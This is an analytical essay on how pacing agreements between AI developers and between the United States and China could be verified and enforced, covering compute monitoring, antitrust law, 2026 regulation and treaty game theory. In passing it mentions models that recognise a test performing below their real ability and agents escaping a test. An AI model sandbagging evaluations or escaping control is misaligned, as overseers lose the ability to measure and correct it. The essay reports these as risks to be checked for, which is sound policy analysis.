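Training a large model takes many chips working together for a long time, which is hard to hide completely. Developers measure the computation used in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the calculations a chip performs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can do up to about 10¹⁵ a second at the precision used for training, though perhaps only 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. With cooling and networking, those chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph a data centre that large, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses.

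Inspectors could also count chips. One company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, so the parties could register each one at the factory and record where it goes. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips registered to a data centre were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. This check would not find chips that were never registered.

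Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Training usually requires chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires less, so devices attached to the network could help tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers.

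Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could later repeat small parts of the training and check that they got the same weights. This would make the record hard to fake, but inspectors would need a secure place to repeat the training without taking the model away.

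Hardware might also enforce a limit instead of only reporting a breach. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed putting a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that would show signs of tampering. The processor could block a training job that broke the agreed rules. Some chips can already prove which software they started with, but their designers mainly wanted to protect customers' data, not to stop an owner willing to open the machine.

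| Check | What worked by 2025 | What still needed development |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and power records** | Finding large data centres | Telling training from other work |
| **Chip registers and site visits** | Counting declared chips, if the owner consents | Finding undeclared chips |
| **Devices that monitor networks or power** | Ordinary sensors and network equipment | Versions that resist tampering and protect secrets |
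| **Repeating pieces of a training run** | The basic method | Secure use on the largest models |
| **Chips that refuse forbidden work** | Some security features | New hardware, and time to replace existing chips |

Two reports from 2025 reached similar conclusions about how ready the verification methods were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods. One is built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A party that cheated would have to defeat several at once, but many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested by serious attempts to break them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, adds that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who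 can walk through a data centre need tamper-proof sensors less.

Limits on the size of a single training run have since become less useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Laws in California and New York use that figure to identify frontier models. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding it in one run, because better methods now matter more than a bigger run. Companies still need huge amounts of computing power for experiments, so a limit on the total used for research would be harder to avoid, but inspectors would have to separate that use from computing for paying customers.

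### How much can a rival afford to show?

More inspection makes cheating easier to catch, but what inspectors see may help an enemy attack a state that is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable. If no such level exists, the two sides will go on arming even though both would be better off with an agreement they could check.

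Developers fear losing trade secrets more than being attacked. The prisoner's dilemma from earlier can show what this does to a pact. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a period, cheating 5 and mutual racing 1. Suppose inspection costs a developer c a period in leaked secrets, after counting anything it learns from its rival, and that inspection stops if the pact collapses. If inspectors catch a breach after one period, the lowest discount factor that sustains the pact is

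2/(4 − c).

With no leaks, the minimum is 0.5, as before. If close inspection has a c of 1.5, the minimum is 0.8. Lighter inspection might reduce c to 0.5 but take four periods to find a breach, which would raise the minimum to about 0.87. In this example, the pact is easier to sustain with close inspection, even though it leaks more. Once c reaches 2, no pact is worth keeping, however quickly inspectors catch a cheat.

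A leader has more secrets to lose than its rivals and less to learn, so it may refuse an inspection that they welcome. This helps explain why Anthropic removed so much from METR's report, although a company that wanted to conceal its conduct could give the same reason.

Trade secrets are also harder to protect than most weapons. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build a better one, but a new training method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. If methods now drive progress more than the size of a training run, as Kaplan says, a single leak could save a rival months of work. Scher and Thiergart advise making up for missing technology with more access, but that would expose more secrets to people who could remember them.

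Publishing perplexity figures reveals relatively little. Competitors can learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures how far each company has got, but very little about how it got there. An intermediary can also keep the details to itself, as Fides did for the cardboard cartel. Devices that report only whether a run stayed within the limit would reveal even less, but both sides would have to trust them. Each side would want to take one apart to make sure the other had not built in a way to spy or cheat.

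### Breaches that are hard to see

A new data centre or a public release is difficult to hide. It is much harder to detect a company that obeys a limit on training but uses the time to develop better methods on small models, so that it can leap ahead once the limit ends. The evidence would be in researchers' conversations, and evaluators at OpenAI can't read the company's internal messages.

A developer could also stop just short of a capability limit. It might finish a strong base model but postpone the reinforcement learning that would take it past the limit. Its rivals would see a compliant score, even though a short period of further training would put the developer in breach. Models that recognise a test may also perform below their real ability without anyone at the company intending it, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from cheating.

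Safeguards can weaken while formally remaining in place. For example, a monitoring system may keep producing alerts that nobody has time to read. Evaluators who stay for months have a fair chance of noticing this, but those who stay for three weeks probably don't.

The wording of a pact can make some breaches easier to find. If a pact bans all use of a new model for 14 days, an evaluator with access to the computer logs needs to find only one use to show a breach. Anthropic's waiting period is harder to check because it exempts safety research, but a total ban would hold up the research that the delay is supposed to allow.

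## What would the law have to permit or require?

Developers might break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they could check one another's conduct perfectly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business deal, so the Supreme Court has limited the ban to unreasonable restraints.

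Courts use one of two tests to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. They treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or per se, whatever their effect. Price-fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall into this group. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. Felstead notes that most American cases fall under the rule of reason. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice of test to decide whether a pacing agreement is legal.

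A joint slowdown looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to produce less, or later, than they would have separately. A good motive probably would not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

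Encouragement from officials is not much protection either. In 1940 the Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said federal officials had known and approved, but they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore be a weak defence for companies that agreed to a slowdown at one of the Accord's meetings.

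The Justice Department can prosecute companies under the Act, and states, customers and competitors can sue them. Private claimants can recover three times their losses, so a slowdown that cost customers $1 billion could cost the developers $3 billion. In the repeated game, this risk has the same effect as leaked secrets, so developers would have to be more patient to keep the pact.

Sharing data about threats is legally much safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law in 2015. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the 2014 statement covered threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or business plans. A developer that learns how a rival's agents escaped a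 test can fix its own tests and still release its next model whenever it likes.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

The table sorts the main forms of cooperation by legal risk. It largely follows Felstead, who examined a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing when a model fails a test of dangerous abilities.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer pauses alone** | Very low | There is no agreement |
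| **Sharing data on cyber threats** | Very low | The 2015 law exempts it |
| **Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports** | Low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| **A common auditor whose findings stop every developer** | High, with an arguable defence | One company's failed test restricts another's output |
| **Common thresholds that developers negotiate** | High | Each agrees to hold back products it could build |
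| **A joint pause or speed limit** | Highest | It openly limits output |
| **A pause required by law** | None | The companies are obeying the law |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives shared tests some extra protection. Courts must judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it would not cover a slowdown.

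Developers that share an auditor could argue that its tests are objective and that nobody is using them to hold back a rival. They might cite a 1984 case about college sport, in which the Supreme Court declined to treat a restriction as automatically illegal because teams can't play without common rules. The comparison is weak, since a company can sell an AI model without its rivals' help.

Holland & Knight suggests that developers would have a much stronger position in court if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. But that arrangement would remove the promise not to race, which is what makes a pacing pact worth having.

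### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Both can be right, because existing law probably allows the companies to discuss safety techniques, but Amodei's plan also included common limits on the rate of progress, which are among the riskier items in the table.

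The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to keep out newcomers. Ferguson was giving his own opinion and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance.

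Their Democratic predecessors were not keen on an exemption either. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job, said companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products and the law did not prohibit legitimate safety work.

Some smaller competitors suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

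Regulation can protect large firms even if nobody intends it to. Suppose audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. One answer is to exempt smaller companies. The framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A size threshold also brings newcomers under the same rules as the leaders once they catch up.

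A slowdown that bound only the leading developers would help Gomez's company catch up, so it would be a poor barrier to entry. Gomez's objection is stronger against a waiver for private talks, because the leading developers could use those talks to choose safety standards that they already meet and their rivals don't. Felstead would allow joint pauses only through a transparent, time-limited process open to review, which would make it harder to choose standards in this way.

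Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One recalled that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. A developer could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would respond to a specific plan. But guidance restrains only the agency that issues it. Customers and states can still sue, and a later administration can reverse it. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000.

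Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports. A joint slowdown would need Congress either to exempt it or to require it.

### Can the government enforce a voluntary promise?

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has enforced this ban for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order settling charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. Usually, a first deception leads to an order, and large fines follow only if the company breaks it.

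The FTC could easily bring a case against a developer that advertised outside audits without having an auditor. A promise to take adequate time would be much harder to enforce, because nobody could say when the company had broken it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker waits 14 days before using a new model in research. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and its rivals can't then sue under this law.

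Strict enforcement could also discourage companies from making detailed safety commitments, because investigators can check those more easily than a general statement that a company takes safety seriously. California avoids part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, but its maximum fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force it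 to change how it designs models. The subpoenas do not show that either company deceived anyone. But a developer that expects investigators to compare its conduct with its public statements has a reason, beyond any the Accord provides, to keep its word.

### The release controls of June 2026

The government can also pressure developers that have made no promise. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which officials could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory.

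The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

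These events show that the American government can stop a release within days, so it could act as a third-party guarantor of a safety pact, though an unpredictable one. If the criteria are secret, developers can't tell in advance what will bring a penalty. An administration could also use the same power against a company it disliked. Controls on release do little about recursive self-improvement, because a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research.

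### Amodei's five principles

A law could set the criteria in public and bind every frontier developer at once. Amodei proposed five principles for one in the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe them in more detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
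2. The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Each company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Developers that reached a capability threshold could not train or deploy more capable models without matching gains in safety and security.

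The waiting period would slow development by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the newest model could help a developer build its successor in 90 days, and the previous one would take 180. With a 60-day wait, the older model would do a third of the work before the newest took over, and the job would take 120 days. If the two models needed only 30 and 60 days, the wait would double the time to 60 days. The rule can therefore have a bigger proportional effect as AI speeds up research, but it doesn't guarantee that the job takes at least 60 days. If the newest model needed 10 days and the older one 20, the developer could finish in 20 days with the older model, before the wait ended.

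Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, similarly objected that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The capability thresholds might do so if they were strict enough, but Amodei's outline doesn't specify how strict they would be. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubted that anyone could reliably judge how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would carry on as before with official approval, another form of regulatory capture.

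### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic had circulated a very different draft bill in October. It required testing, public reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. But the government could block a model only if there was an imminent danger that it would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

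Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, first called the draft "pretty reasonable", in comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He saw some sense in limiting emergency powers that a president might abuse against a particular company. Anthropic had good reason to worry about such abuse after June.

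Fear of abuse is a better reason for going to a judge than for the high threshold for harm. A court could prevent a vindictive order just as well if the threshold were ten deaths. By the end of November, Bullock was much harsher, saying the draft contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay and that he expected Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles a top priority. Anthropic's support for a specific bill with a waiting period would be better evidence than either essay.

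### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the president has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

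Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

Some Republicans are interested in working with Democrats on AI. Senator Ted Cruz hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus whose three leaders include a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and the Democrat Greg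 Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

The most developed bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

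The sponsors' main difficulty is preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 a 269-page bipartisan draft combined audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and originally barred states from adding their own rules on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports.

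On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Technology companies want one national standard because states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025. The CCIA, their trade association, estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about 94 per cent of that is extra tax revenue that the association, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

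Anthropic has held several positions on whether federal law should override state laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that in June the company would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Its October draft would override some state laws, and in November Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

### Which designs could outlast a majority?

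An executive order is the easiest arrangement to reverse. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, and the next president could do the same to Trump's framework.

Audits and embedded evaluators have better prospects. Politicians in both parties already support audits, which delay a developer much less than a waiting period would. Testing firms would come to depend on the work, and insurers could use the results to set premiums, so both would have a reason to defend the law, as airlines did after deregulation. The framework Anthropic proposed in June would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so testing firms could not win clients by being lenient.

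A power to block AI models is more likely to last if the law requires a judge's approval and public criteria for using it. A president from either party could use the power, so both parties have reason to want a check on it.

A harder choice is whether the federal law should preempt stricter state laws. If it doesn't, developers still face California's rules when a later administration stops enforcing the federal ones. If it does, that protection disappears, but companies have a reason to defend the federal law because its repeal would expose them to state laws again. Leaving state laws in force is safer for a pact because it doesn't depend on continued federal enforcement, but preemption may be easier to get past a Republican president.

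The waiting period would be hardest to keep because it would cost the leading developers most, and they can afford to lobby against it every year. Anthropic, which proposed the wait, spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The public would benefit mainly from accidents that did not happen, which few voters would notice. Congress could make the wait harder to undo by writing it into law and letting an agency lengthen but not shorten it. An antitrust exemption should instead expire unless Congress renews it, so that developers would have to show regularly that they were using it for safety.

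## Could the United States and China keep an agreement to limit AI?

An American law can slow American developers, but Chinese developers could overtake them in the meantime. Only an agreement with China could prevent that, and no outside body would enforce it. Rival states have made such agreements before. How well they kept them depended largely on whether cheating could be detected and on what a country lost by cheating or staying out.

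### Three treaties

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each side's inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice and permanently monitored the gates of a missile plant.

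The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later dated the first flights to the late 2000s. Russia denied the charge. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and withdrew from the treaty that August. The timing fits the idea that inspections deter cheating, but Russia also had new reasons to cheat, because China and other neighbours had missiles of the kind it had given up. American officials complained too that the treaty did not bind China.

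The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country had a reason to let others make the cuts, so the protocol barred members from trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made joining worthwhile once enough others had joined. Suppose a country saves 3 units a year by staying out but loses 0.05 units for each trading partner that belongs. It does better by joining only if more than 60 of its partners belong. The threat to restrict trade was believable because the ban benefited members by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the protocol. From 1990 richer members also helped to pay poorer members' costs, and China and India then joined.

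The Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy case. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth more than 60 times the cost even if no other country acted. The agreement could also withstand some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2013, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The five-year delay in detection did limited harm because nobody can gain a decisive advantage by making insulation foam with a banned chemical.

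The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors or trade penalties. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets joined the convention and secretly expanded their weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992.

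Like biology, AI research has many peaceful uses and can be done in ordinary buildings, but large training runs are much harder to hide. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol might also work against third countries, which could lose access to advanced chips if they stayed out of a pact. They are less useful between the United States and China, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China and so has less trade left to threaten. The United States could offer to relax those restrictions instead, but more chips would also help China catch up if the pact failed.

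### A pause with a clock

A pause could become harder to keep with each month, even if both countries obeyed it perfectly. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains why, using a model of two countries in which the follower is six months behind the leader.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it draws closer, so it slows down. In a simplified version of the model, the time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is

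(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u,

where u is the progress it gets from diffusion divided by the progress it gets from its own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, the ratio is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan sets the full model to give the same 12 months.

Suppose both countries pause and the follower then secretly resumes. The leader has 12 months to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. This period is the response window, the time a party has to respond to a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. If the leader needs a month to restart, the window is 11 months.

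Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year, which doubles the speed of research. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but a follower that cheats later closes it sooner because its research is faster. It catches up in 8.61 months if it cheats one year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it cheats after two years.

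The shorter the window for catching a breach and responding, the better inspection must be. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pact and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but only 1 if inspectors catch it within the window, because the other country then resumes racing. Cheating therefore brings no gain once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. With a 12-month window, inspectors can reach that chance even if they would take 31 months on average to find a breach. With a window of 5.74 months, they have to find it in 15 months on average.

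Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from having a pact instead of a race. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 would let inspectors find a breach in 18 months on average. Inspection at that speed can deter cheating only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, a threshold Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that threshold 18.9 months into the pause.

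| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that deters cheating (months) | Value of the pact after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

By month 24, each country would get less from the pact than the payoff of 1 it would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would want to pay them.

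If inspection were just good enough to deter a calculating government, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. A government that feared a reckless rival would probably want more inspection than that. Cutting the chance to 10 per cent would take six times as much inspection at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

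### How long is long enough?

The date at which the pact fails moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pact can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| Each needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
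| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot begin |

Matching safety research helps because it makes a pact safer, and so more valuable, when both countries keep it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying that cut to the example shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. With cheaper inspection, the planned end of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months, because a country that cheated later than 31.8 months in would not catch up before the other restarted on schedule.

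These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration. The example also assumes milder risks than the scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan finds that at that level of risk the leader would rather let a cheating rival pull ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the pact can hold only from then until month 10.4.

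The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. Yet in the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause still loses the race to the final milestone, because the leader restarts and advances faster than the follower. Overtaking therefore matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

Gan's argument that the window shrinks rests on growth in computing power, not on the exact dates. A pact that also limited new chips would therefore make the window shrink more slowly, but it would put a heavy burden on everyone who wanted those chips for other work. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pause at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than two years longer than any window in the table.

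### The advantage of breaking a pact first

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models how much a country would gain by breaking a pact first. Keeping the pact is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth 0. Any race also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. A country that breaks the pact first can therefore expect 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, multiplied by its chance of then winning. It keeps the pact if that chance is below 1/1.35, or 74 per cent. If the breach is detected quickly, the chance stays close to 50 per cent. If winning were worth 2, the limit would drop to 56 per cent, and even a modest head start would tempt a country to break the pact.

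Aarne and Petrie's model gives a reason to prefer chips that report forbidden work over chips that refuse to do it. If one country secretly found a way to unlock its chips, its lead would grow for longer because its rival's chips would stay locked until the rival found a way too. With chips that only report, the rival could start racing as soon as it detected the breach. Locks would be more useful if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that very plausible in 2025.

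The same calculation applies to joining a pact. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, it would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent. China, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, would join even if it saw no danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country in China's position could offer concessions to make the pact worth more to the country in the lead. Their model probably overstates the willingness to join, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose than see everyone die has less to fear from a race, and so less reason to join a pact.

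### Reassurance and exit

A pause would also leave China behind, and China might fear what the United States would do with its lead once the pause ended. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Making a large sacrifice today would prove little, since an aggressive government would do the same if that kept its rivals from attacking before it was ready. A president's promise, even if sincere, might not bind the next president.

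One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is a modern exchange of hostages, in which the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But a country with very advanced AI might become so rich that it could absorb the loss, or so strong that it could take the chips back. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that AI can bring such dominance, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. The prospect of dominance is close to the problem of shifting power that Powell described, and a pact that ended with one country far ahead would only postpone that problem.

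The rules for ending a pact matter from the start. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed comparable treaties, including START, which cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention. None set conditions for declaring that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied country could leave. For an AI pact built around a limit on computing power, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pact by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice.

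Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre, which took about four months, so that the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the pact started building one. In Gan's terms, a rival that needs one or two months to restart could also do so well within four months, so open withdrawal would bring little advantage. The fixed term is riskier because, as Finke acknowledges, developers who expected a limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race, which is the final-period problem from the theory of repeated games.

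Countries that can easily leave a treaty may still be tempted to cheat in secret. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice but stayed in and broke it. If the American accusation is right, Russia did the same with the INF Treaty. Leaving openly would have given their rivals a reason to respond.

### An incident channel, but no limits

American and Chinese diplomacy on AI has so far concentrated on ways to warn each other of incidents. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The talks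 left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

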